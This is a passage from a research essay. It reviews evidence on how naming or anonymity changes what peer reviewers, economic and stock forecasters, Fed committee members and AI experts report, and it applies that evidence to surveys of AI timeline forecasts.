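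These scores cover qualities such as constructiveness and the use of evidence, but a review can score well and still be wrong. Finding a paper's mistakes is a better test of a reviewer's accuracy. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an earlier trial, published by Godlee and colleagues in 1998, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers whose names the authors would learn were no better at detecting its errors. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the trial also varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper.

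Naming made reviewers gentler. In the psychiatry trial, assessors who did not know which reviews were signed rated their tone from 1 (abusive) to 5 (excellent). Signed reviews averaged 4.51 and unsigned ones 4.27, so most reviewers were polite either way. Their recommendations differed more. Reviewers who signed recommended rejecting 18% of papers, compared with 33% for those who did not. The differences in both BMJ trials were in the same direction, though chance could account for each.

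This leniency is a reporting effect directed at the author, who may be able to return the favour or retaliate. Most AI forecasts are not about particular people, but we might expect a similar softening when a forecast does reflect on identifiable people, for example when a researcher doubts that her own employer's programme will succeed.

### Refusing to be named

In the 1999 trial, 44 of the 125 reviewers first asked to be named declined to review (35%), compared with 29 of the 125 first asked to review anonymously (23%). The difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 24, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to twice the observed difference. Nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed named reviewing in principle.

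The 2010 trial had a much higher refusal rate, 568 of the 1,039 people approached, but we cannot attribute it to the prospect of appearing online. Reviewers had to accept or decline before they learned which group their paper was in, and they accepted at nearly the same rate in both. When the first reviewer approached for a paper declined, the usual reason was lack of time. Van Rooyen and colleagues had no ordinary refusal rate from the same period for comparison, because they had entered every eligible paper into the study.

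No reviewers withdrew after learning which group they were in, so the two groups remained comparable. But van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the reviewers who would have changed their reviews most may have declined at the start.

The psychiatry trial allows a rough comparison between reviewers who agreed to take part and those who refused. Of 322 reviewers, 245 (76%) agreed, a figure that *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* cites as encouraging for open review. Some of those who refused kept reviewing for the journal unsigned, and their 57 reviews averaged 2.78 for quality. Among the reviewers who agreed, signed reviews averaged 3.35 and unsigned reviews averaged 3.14. Signing therefore accounts for only 0.21 of the 0.57 gap between the signed reviews and those by reviewers who refused. The other 0.36 comes from the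 difference between the people who agreed and the people who refused.

When reviewers can choose whether to sign each review, its content can affect their choice. The editors of the journal PLoS Medicine encouraged signing for two years but did not require it. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* reports that most reviewers of research articles stayed anonymous and that reviewers were more likely to sign positive reviews. When asked why they would not sign, some wrote "fear", and perhaps the most common answer was "S/he reviews my grants."

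Someone who read only the signed reviews would therefore think reviewers are kinder than they are, even if every review were sincere. Public forecasts about AI could be biased in the same way if researchers whose forecasts would annoy their colleagues are more likely to turn down interviews.

### Candour and care

Anonymity can make respondents less careful as well as more candid. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012), in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, found that fully anonymous students were sometimes more willing to admit to undesirable things, but gave less accurate answers overall and put less effort into the questionnaire. More admissions therefore don't prove that the data are better, unless the organiser can check them as Ong and Weiss did.

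The time reviewers spent supports the same conclusion. In both trials that found a difference, the more exposed reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each review. Their reviews were measurably better only in the psychiatry trial, so they may have spent much of the extra time on wording and on checking for mistakes that would embarrass them.

Whether an organiser should prefer candour or care depends partly on the number of respondents. Suppose that naming experts makes them all shift their forecasts 3 years in the same direction from what they believe, but also makes them careful, so that their remaining errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 years. Anonymous experts report what they believe but answer carelessly, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. For a single expert, the named forecast is better, with a typical error of 5.8 years compared with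 10. Averaging 100 experts nearly cancels the random errors but not the shift, so the typical error is 3.0 years with names and 1.0 without. With these numbers, anonymity gives the better average when there are nine or more experts.

The calculation makes anonymity look better than it should, because it treats careless errors as independent. People who answer in a hurry may all pick the same round number or be swayed by the same hint in the question. Grace and colleagues found that question wording had a large effect on answers in their own survey, and they regard this as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts.

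### Accountability among forecasters

Experiments with forecasters have mostly varied accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's judgement, and have not varied whether a name appears in print. Either can be present without the other. A forecaster in a tournament may use a pseudonym and still see her score after every question, and a commentator may publish under his own name for years without anyone scoring his predictions.

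In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Some had to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome accountability), some for how they had reached them (process accountability), some for both, and a control group for neither. Earlier researchers had warned that people who must answer for outcomes tend to make worse judgements. Chang and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability has long-term benefits when conditions are uncertain and changing.

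Other work by psychologists in the same circle reports mixed effects of accountability. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability improved calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur. But *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability did not generally improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance, and sometimes worsened it. Forecasting when HLMI will arrive is arguably both politically charged and heavily dependent on chance.

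ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, asks financial experts for their forecasts every month and publishes the combined results. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) describe a trial under way within this survey. They tell a randomly chosen group of the experts what share of their colleagues gave a lower forecast of German growth than they did last time, and then check whether the experts change their next forecast.

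An expert who learns that 80% of her colleagues gave lower forecasts than she did may lower her next one because she feels safer closer to the group, or because she takes her colleagues' views as evidence. If she raises it, she may want to stand out. The survey names nobody in either group, so the trial can test whether unnamed respondents react to their colleagues' forecasts, but not what naming them would add. Hack and colleagues do not appear to have published any results. They posted the design in October 2025 on a website where researchers collect predictions of a study's findings, and predictions closed at the end of February 2026.

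Earlier research suggests that some experts will react. In *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009) found that forecasters, particularly young ones and those who managed portfolios, took account of the consensus they expected, although they had no incentive to herd. Rangvid and colleagues attribute this to the fact that share prices depend on what other investors believe. The arrival of an AI milestone depends much less on what forecasters believe about one another, so this reason for following the consensus should be weaker among AI researchers.

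### Applying the results to distant AI milestones

Ong and Weiss's experiment found the largest effect of these, but it is the hardest to apply to AI surveys. A student who has cheated knows it, and his answer is either true or false, whereas a researcher asked about HLMI has no such fact to hide. She may think any date between 2035 and 2060 is reasonable, and may not feel that she has misled anyone if she gives 2045 in private and 2050 in print. This could make small adjustments common among named forecasters, but Ong and Weiss's result can't be used to estimate their size in years.

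The penalties also differ. A student who admits to cheating might fear punishment or disgrace, whereas a forecaster risks looking foolish to colleagues or disloyal to an employer. Reviewers face similar risks to forecasters, and naming them shifted their verdicts by 4 to 15 percentage points in the three signing trials. The reporting effect on AI forecasts is more likely to resemble this than the 49 points among the cheaters, although verdicts and dates are measured in different units. The trials give no reason to expect named forecasts to be generally earlier or later, because reviewers leaned towards what the author wanted to hear, and different AI researchers have different audiences to please.

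The evidence on whether naming makes respondents more careful is weaker still for distant milestones, because forecasters can be held accountable for accuracy only once the outcome is known, which may take decades for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters cannot be calibrated directly on AGI. They recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. A trial that assigned AI experts to make named or unnamed forecasts could use such questions to measure care. But it might miss any loss of candour in forecasts about the 2040s, because forecasters have a stronger reason to say what they believe when they expect their audience to check their answers within a year.

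The findings on refusals apply more directly to expert surveys, since people can object to being named whether or not the question has a known answer. How much refusals can bias a survey depends partly on how many people would have answered without their names. Suppose that half of 1,000 experts expect a milestone within 20 years and half expect it later. At the refusal rates of the 1999 trial, 770 would answer without their names and 650 with them. In the worst case, the 120 who drop out all come from the same half. If they all expect the milestone later, the share of respondents who expect it within 20 years rises from 50% to 59%. But busy experts often ignore surveys. If only 300 of the 1,000 would have answered without their names, losing 120 people from the same half would raise the share to 83%.

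## Economic and financial forecasters with and without their names

Economics offers the best evidence from everyday forecasting because survey organisers have collected the same kinds of forecast with and without names for decades, and the outcomes arrive quickly. An economist who forecasts first-quarter US growth in mid-February can check her figure against the first official estimate at the end of April. Within a few years, researchers have a long enough record to see whether her errors follow a pattern, but nobody will have such a record for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence.

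The weakness of this evidence is that economists were not randomly assigned to be named or anonymous. The named and anonymous panels contain different people, who may have joined for different reasons.

### The panels

The best-known survey that publishes forecasts without names is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Two professional bodies started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, about 40 economists forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures for the current quarter and the next four. Croushore and Stark, who were both on the survey's staff at different times, explain in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2019) that the staff publish a list of participants but identify each forecast only by an identification number.

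*Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reports that when an economist changes firms, the identification number either moves with the economist or stays with the firm, depending on whose forecast it seems to be, so one number can stand for more than one person. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, with just under 60 respondents on average.

The *Wall Street Journal* has printed economists' forecasts since 1981, along with each economist's name and employer. Twelve economists took part in January 1982 and 55 in July 2002. *Business Week* ran a named survey every year, and the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators also publishes attributed forecasts.

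Academics and other users have pressed the Philadelphia staff to release the names. Croushore and Stark write that they have "fought hard against these requests", because they fear that forecasters would start to seek publicity.

### Who departs furthest from the average

Their fear comes from a 2002 study by the economist Owen Lamont. Lamont reasoned that forecasters who own their firms gain most from publicity, and he found that they made more extreme forecasts in the *Business Week* survey than other economists. Forecasters also moved further from the average forecast as they grew older.

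Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, applied similar tests to the *Wall Street Journal* panel. Independent forecasters again seemed to make more radical predictions than those at banks and securities firms, but Mitchell and Pearce did not find that forecasts became more extreme with age. Having their names printed presumably gave these economists a reason to think carefully about interest rates, but the paper found that most of them still predicted less accurately than a "random walk", which here means assuming that the rate will stay where it is.

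The gap between independent forecasters and bank economists fits the theory that publicity rewards unusual forecasts. But it could also arise because a bank economist's colleagues may question an odd figure before it goes out, whereas someone working alone may sincerely believe it and publish it. Everyone in both panels was named, so the comparison cannot show what the independents would have forecast anonymously.

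Stark tried to fill this gap in 1997 by repeating Lamont's analysis on the Philadelphia survey. He found no sign of the pattern, and Croushore and Stark infer that its participants had no incentive to distort their forecasts. (Ottaviani and Sørensen cited Stark's analysis as confirming that the incentives were similar in both kinds of survey, which is hard to reconcile with Stark's own account.) However, the two panels contained different economists, which may explain why the pattern is missing. Lamont's method also compares forecasters with one another, so it would not detect exaggeration if everyone in the Philadelphia survey exaggerated to the same degree.

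### Testing for exaggeration without names

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, devised a test that can detect exaggeration even when every forecaster exaggerates. It works because, if a forecaster makes the best use of what she knows, nothing she knew at the time will help predict her error. If her errors are predictable, their direction shows which information she gave too much weight and which too little.

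Gemmi and Valchev separated news that every forecaster can see from news that reaches only one of them, such as a change in her own model. For the shared news they used the average forecast from the previous round of the Philadelphia survey, which everyone can read by the time they submit their next figures. They then estimated this relationship:

error = *a* + *b* × (own revision) + *c* × (previous average − own previous forecast)

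The error is the outcome minus the forecast. If forecasters use all their information well, *b* and *c* are both zero. A negative *b* means they react too strongly to their own news. A positive *c* means they give the shared news too little weight compared with their own, and a negative *c* means too much, as they would if they were herding.

For economic growth three quarters ahead, *b* was −0.34 and *c* was 0.57. Suppose that an economist predicted 2% growth last quarter and that the average forecast was also 2%. If she now raises her forecast to 3% because her own model has changed, growth will on average be 2.66% (ignoring the constant *a*), so she has raised it too far. If the average forecast was instead 3% and she raises hers from 2% to only 2.4%, growth will on average be about 2.8%, so she should have raised it roughly twice as much.

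At this horizon, *c* was positive in all 15 series that Gemmi and Valchev examined, ranging from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. In 12 of the 15, *b* was negative and statistically significant. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, which many economists attribute to a psychological bias. Gemmi and Valchev argue that a simple tendency to overreact would also apply to shared news, whereas these forecasters underreacted to it.

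Their explanation is that forecasters want to stand out. In their model, each forecaster tries to be accurate but also gains from being far from the average. The strength of the second motive is λ, which is zero for an honest forecaster, positive for one who wants to stand out and negative for one who herds. She reports

belief + λ/(1 − λ) × (belief − the average she expects)

If λ is 0.5, an economist who believes growth will be 3% and expects the average forecast to be 2.5% reports 3.5%. Gemmi and Valchev estimated λ separately for 13 of the series and found an average of about 0.7. At that value, the same economist would report 4.2%.

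### What honest forecasts would have looked like

Gemmi and Valchev used the model to infer forecasters' beliefs from their published forecasts. They estimate that honest forecasts of economic growth would have shown 56% less spread. The average of these forecasts would have been less accurate, as the theory predicts, with a mean squared error 47% higher.

In their introduction, Gemmi and Valchev say that true beliefs are 20–80% less dispersed than the published forecasts, and that strategic behaviour makes the average 30–100% more precise. In their detailed results, the reduction in dispersion varies more widely, from 18% for business investment to 98% for both federal and state and local government spending. It is hard to believe that economists who disagree publicly about government spending agree almost completely in private, so the model may be attributing some real disagreement to strategy.

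The model also explains only part of the original finding. It was not fitted to *c*, and for growth it predicts 0.13, compared with the observed 0.57. Gemmi and Valchev take this as a sign that their estimates are cautious, but it could equally mean that something besides the wish to stand out keeps forecasters from using shared information.

### Strategy or overconfidence

Marinovic and colleagues warned that overconfidence can look like strategic exaggeration in their estimates. Gemmi and Valchev accept that overconfidence could also explain their main result, so they ran two further tests.

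First, they examined the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets US interest rates. The Fed releases these forecasts only after five years, so its economists have little reason to make them stand out. The table compares the weight *c* in the two sets of forecasts, with the standard error of each estimate in brackets. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is statistically significant.

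| Forecast, three quarters ahead | Philadelphia survey | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, adjusted for inflation | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| Economic growth, not adjusted for inflation | 0.75 (0.07) | −0.03 (0.24) |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.68 (0.08) | 1.11 (0.39) |
| Unemployment | 0.44 (0.11) | −0.10 (0.09) |
| Housing starts | 0.78 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.18) |
| Federal government spending | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.46 (0.21) |

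In eight of the 11 series Gemmi and Valchev could compare, the staff showed no significant bias towards their own news or against shared news. Gemmi and Valchev mention government spending as the only exception, but their figures also show a large and significant underreaction to shared news about consumer prices. The staff estimates are less certain because they use only one forecast per quarter, compared with about 40 from the panel. For inflation-adjusted growth, the plausible range for the staff runs from about −0.13 to 0.57, which just reaches the estimate for the Philadelphia panel. The difference between the staff and the panel is clear for unemployment and housing.

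Even a clear difference does not prove that the panel members were posturing. Croushore and Stark cite research from 2000 showing that the Fed's staff predicted growth and inflation better than the Philadelphia panel, apparently because the Fed devotes so many resources to forecasting. The staff also write their forecast together, and discussion may temper one economist's excessive faith in her own model. Overconfidence could therefore be weaker at the Fed for reasons unrelated to publicity.

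The second test compared how forecasters used two kinds of shared news, the latest official data and the average forecast. They gave too little weight to both, especially the average forecast. This supports the strategic explanation, because someone who wants to differ from her rivals has a particular reason to move away from their average. But an economist who simply thinks little of her rivals' forecasting would also give their average too little weight.

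Gemmi and Valchev's estimates fell on both sides of zero when they used the previous average forecast by itself, instead of its distance from the forecaster's own last forecast. They argue that this simpler method is misleading because it leaves out what the forecaster already believed. Their preferred results barely changed when they removed extreme forecasts, which can make forecasters seem to overreact if some are mistakes.

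In *Biased surveys*, the version published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) keep the strategic explanation and report that further tests of the model's predictions support it. The trial that Hack and colleagues designed for German financial experts could separate the two motives more directly.

### Public forecasts in an anonymous survey

Gemmi and Valchev's result is puzzling at first because the Philadelphia survey prints no names beside its forecasts, so a participant cannot win publicity by exaggerating there. They explain that participants also make public forecasts and give the survey the same figures. Marinovic and colleagues had heard this from people in the industry, and Gemmi and Valchev found direct evidence of it in Europe.

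The European Central Bank asked its panel members whether they prepare a new forecast for the survey or send in their latest existing one. In 2008 more than 90% said they sent in their latest one, and in 2013 more than 80% did. Gemmi and Valchev report that forecasts in the Philadelphia survey and in Blue Chip show essentially the same patterns. In both, individuals overreact and the average moves too slowly.

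A "latest available" forecast might come from a confidential report to the economist's employer rather than from one she published under her own name. The question went to the European panel, so we can't tell from the answers how many members of the Philadelphia panel reuse their published forecasts. If most of them do, we would expect Stark to have found Lamont's pattern there, unless the Philadelphia panel has too few publicity-seekers for it to show. Clements and colleagues write only that anonymity "may discourage" strategic reporting.

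If forecasters reuse their named forecasts in unnamed surveys, comparing the two can miss the effect of publicity on what they report. Suppose an economist believes growth will be 2% but tells the *Wall Street Journal* 3% because a bold forecast brings in clients. If she then copies 3% onto the unnamed Philadelphia form, her two answers will match, and even a person-by-person comparison would not reveal that publicity had raised both by a point.

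Copying also weakens the survey's anonymity. Anyone could compare the numbered forecasts with those in a named survey, and a respondent who gave the same unusual figures to both for several quarters would be easy to recognise.

### Stock analysts who lost their names

The financial data company Thomson Reuters created something closer to an experiment when it began publishing some analysts' research anonymously. These analysts work for brokerage houses and predict companies' earnings. Their employers often want to sell other services to the same companies, such as help with issuing shares, and a gloomy forecast can offend a potential client.

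Lin, in *Anonymous Forecasts*, compared the analysts who became anonymous with others whose names remained visible. This guards against mistaking changes that affected all analysts for effects of anonymity. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups had been forecasting earnings 10% too high. If the named group's error then fell to 9%, perhaps because the economy had improved, and the anonymous group's fell to 6%, only the 3-point difference would count as an effect of anonymity.

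After the switch, the anonymous analysts became less optimistic and more accurate relative to the named ones. Investors also had better information about companies that many anonymous analysts covered. Lin concludes that anonymous analysts faced less pressure from their employers to please clients.

If analysts had been too optimistic, lower forecasts would be more accurate even if nobody had worked harder, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that anonymity made analysts more careful. It does suggest that any loss of care was too small to cancel the benefit of greater candour.

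The effects were larger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources. This is good evidence that anonymity itself mattered, because there is no obvious reason a change in the economy or in accounting rules would affect these analysts more. The effects were also larger where the brokerage had no investment banking relationship with the company. This may be because a company that already does business with a brokerage knows who its analyst is, so removing her name from a database does little to hide her identity.

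Lin's design cannot rule out every other difference between the two groups. If brokerages had some say in whether their analysts' names appeared, those that chose anonymity may already have been planning to make their research more independent. Some analysts may also have left or joined because of the change. The analysts' employers still knew who had made each forecast, so the results apply only to hiding analysts' names from the public and the companies they cover.

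AI researchers at company laboratories may face similar pressure. Brokerages wanted high earnings forecasts, but whether early or late forecasts of AI milestones suit an AI company depends on its circumstances.

### Central bankers who learned that they were on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides evidence about how people speak in private and in public. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish all future ones after a five-year delay.

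Researchers can therefore compare what the same committee said when its members thought nobody outside would find out with what it said when they knew the public eventually would. Colleagues in the room always knew who was speaking, so only the wider audience changed, as with the peer reviewers whose reports might appear online.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. In a VoxEU column, they add that members had previously made many off-the-cuff remarks and interrupted one another, but later relied more on prepared statements. Before the Fed released any transcripts, Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

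Comparing meetings before and after 1993 is flawed because the economy changed too. Members may have disagreed less in some later years because the right interest rate was easier to see. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing members new to monetary policy with more experienced ones. Newer members still have to build their reputations, so publicity should affect them more, while a recession or a fall in inflation affects the discussion for everyone.

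Hansen and colleagues used software that sorts speech into topics according to which words tend to occur together. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. In the second, they debate how to set interest rates and speak more spontaneously.

In the first part, newer members responded to publicity by using more numbers and covering a wider range of topics, relative to their experienced colleagues, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. In the second part, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement, which looks like conformity.

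To compare the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a speaker's influence by how much other members later discussed the topics the speaker had raised, using a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over the topics Greenspan discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit was at least as large as the harm.

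The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that speech changed. Colleagues may have taken up a newcomer's topics because she presented them more clearly in a prepared statement, not because she knew more. The comparison also depends on newer and more experienced members changing in the same way without the transcripts. It cannot detect any effect that publicity had on both groups equally, so if the veterans became more guarded too, the total loss of candour was larger than the estimate.

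Even a five-year delay did not prevent these changes. The results suggest that in a named survey of AI researchers, people early in their careers would alter their answers most. Hansen and colleagues cite a study from 2000 with a similar result, in which inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the average forecast than experienced ones. But the committee members had to make a decision together, and open disagreement could delay it or embarrass the chairman. A researcher who fills in a form alone has less reason to hide her disagreement.

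## Named and anonymous forecasts about AI compared

AI researchers have no record of named and anonymous forecasts like the one economists have. Most studies of AI forecasts compare one group's public statements with another group's survey answers, and the two groups often had different milestones in mind.

### Public statements and surveys

The broadest comparison starts from a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to compile it. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later cut the original 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, statements that did not seem to concern general AI, and survey results that the compilers had entered as one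 person's view. It also added some missing predictions.

Few of the people who made public statements said when they thought AI would become more likely than not, so AI Impacts inferred a year from what they did say. It recorded 2045 for "AI will arrive in about 2045". If someone merely agreed that AI would exist by 2060, it recorded 2060, even though the speaker might have thought AI more likely than not by 2030. Some of the recorded years are therefore later than the speakers really expected. Survey respondents more often gave the year in which they thought the odds would be even, so a fairer comparison would probably put the public statements somewhat earlier.

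AI Impacts sorted the speakers into AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others, and matched each survey with the speakers most like its respondents. The table uses AI Impacts' names for the surveys, most of which refer to an organiser or a conference. A range in the table means that the survey's respondents came from more than one group.

| Survey | Main respondents | Median of similar public statements | Median of survey | Difference (years) |
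|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

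In a separate summary, AI Impacts says the survey forecasts are zero to two decades later than those in the statements, or "roughly a decade", but on another page it puts the difference at less than a decade. The table can support either description. The four numerical differences average just under ten years, but counting the three surveys within range as zero lowers the average to less than six years and makes the median zero.

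The largest difference, for the Bainbridge survey, is also the least reliable. AI Impacts used a median of 2062 for the "others" here, but elsewhere on the same page it gives 2101 for the six of them who spoke in or after 2000. (The 2062 figure may include three people who spoke earlier.) With 2101, the Bainbridge survey's forecast would be 16 years earlier than the public statements instead of 23 years later. The two Kruel rows are also weak evidence, because they come from interviews that AI Impacts places somewhere between statements and surveys and includes in both datasets. Some of the same answers therefore appear on both sides of the comparison.

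A researcher's field seems to matter more than whether the forecast came from a statement or a survey. Among people who made statements in or after 2000, AI researchers had a median forecast 18 years later than AGI researchers, a larger difference than the whole gap between statements and surveys. Survey results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll at a conference for people trying to build AGI, who are "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about when human-level AI will arrive. All the groups are also small, with only 13 AGI researchers and 16 AI researchers among those who made recent statements, so putting a few people in the wrong category could shift a median noticeably.

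### Why early predictions reach the public record

Even if everyone is sincere, early dates may be easier to find in print. AI Impacts (2015) suggests that people who expect AI within ten years will be more concerned about it than people who expect it in a century, so they will write about it more, and publishers will be more interested in what they write. People also like to state opinions they think others do not share, which should bring both very early and very late dates into print. People are also more likely to join a field if they expect it to progress quickly, but this affects expert surveys as well as public statements.

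People who compile predictions can add another bias by recording "AI by year X" but not "no AI by year X". For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The original MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers kept the first answer and dropped the other two. If the question had mentioned 40 years, the same people would have supplied predictions of 40 years. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries from its own version of the dataset.

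The same bias can arise even if the compiler is careful. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and those who expect it later have no reason to. If each writer expects AI in the middle of their decade, the median of all ten beliefs is 2050, but the median of the five published ones is 2025.

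AI Impacts treats the gap between surveys and public statements as a rough measure of these biases, and concludes that they make the median public statement less than a decade too early. This assumes that people would give the same date in both settings. But AI Impacts also notes that survey respondents answer "relatively anonymously", so part of the gap could come from what people are willing to say under their own names.

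Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed the MIRI dataset earlier, also found that surveys gave later dates than public statements did. AI Impacts objects that all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the public statements were from recent decades, so the two sets differ in much more than whether people were answering a survey. It adds that a comparison within the same period might have shown a larger gap. All six statements in the dataset from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the 63 respondents in an early survey by Michie gave a median of 50 years. However, six statements are very few, and Michie does not appear to have offered any option between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected AI in 30 years would have had to choose a figure that was too low or too high.

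### Martin Ford's interviews

Most people in the MIRI dataset had chosen to make a prediction. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford instead asked each of his interviewees for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. They included some of the best-known people in the field, such as Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. The Verge (2018) reports that 18 of the 23 gave a date and that only two let Ford attach their names. Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. The other 16 gave their dates confidentially, although the book identifies all 23 interviewees and presents their general views on AI. The average of all 18 dates was 2099.

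The two named dates were the earliest and the latest of the 18. A reader who saw only those two would think the experts were split between 11 years and 182 years, with nobody in between. Their average falls between 2114 and 2115, about 17 years later than the average of about 2097 for the 16 unnamed dates. Even this moderate difference is partly luck, because if either man had withheld his name, the only named date would have been Kurzweil's 2029 or Brooks's 2200.

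If willingness to be named were unrelated to the date forecast, the chance that the two named people would be the two at the extremes would be 1 in 153. We should not take that figure too literally, because somebody noticed the pattern only after seeing the forecasts. Still, the pattern fits AI Impacts' suggestion that people with unusual views in either direction are the most likely to state them publicly. Kurzweil also had little to lose by giving his name, since he had already bet on 2029 for a related milestone.

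Ford thought many interviewees withheld their names because the question is so hard to answer. He told The Verge that those who chose shorter time frames were "probably concerned about being held to it". The next two dates after Kurzweil's were 2036 and 2038, so the people who gave them could expect to be checked within a couple of decades. If Ford is right, fear of being publicly wrong keeps some early dates out of the public record, which works against the biases that AI Impacts describes.

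Five people gave no date. Some experts think nobody can know when the necessary breakthroughs will come. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, said in his interview that making a quantitative prediction felt "quite futile". Leaving such people out doesn't necessarily change the average, but it makes the field seem more willing to predict than it is.

Ford noticed that his average was much later than the results of earlier surveys, which tended to fall around 30 years ahead. Several of his interviewees were in their seventies, and he suggested that older researchers may be more pessimistic. In the MIRI dataset, however, AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and the expected wait (r = −0.017). Part of the difference could come from using an average, which a few very late dates can make much later. Without Brooks, Ford's average is six years earlier, at 2093.

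Ford's interviews are good evidence that prominent experts avoid publishing dates. They don't measure how much experts change their dates for publication, because nobody in his survey gave one date confidentially and another publicly.

### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

Company leaders state their expectations publicly more readily. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. Hassabis put AGI "probably three to five years away". Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no year but said his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

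Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. They ran the first three surveys of this panel, 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and asked how the experts would describe AI progress in 2030. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, the closest of three scenarios to what some of the leaders predict, and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI stays close to its current abilities.

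In April and May 2026, the organisers asked about AGI directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it to arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

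The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two median answers gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, not 50%. The same experts gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions. The panel's 2050 date is at least 21 years later than the leaders' dates, and the date when the overall chance reaches 50% is nearly 30 years later.

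#### Definitions and timing

LEAP asked its panel to forecast AGI under a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and over half the panel must agree that it exists. Amodei's "powerful capabilities" could arrive well before such a system. Even if a company leader were forecasting the same system, he might give the year in which his company will build it, while a panellist would add time for it to reach the market and for sceptical colleagues to accept it.

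The definition probably does not explain the whole gap. Murphy and colleagues meant their "rapid" scenario to be close to what some leaders describe, and the experts still gave it less than a 25% chance.

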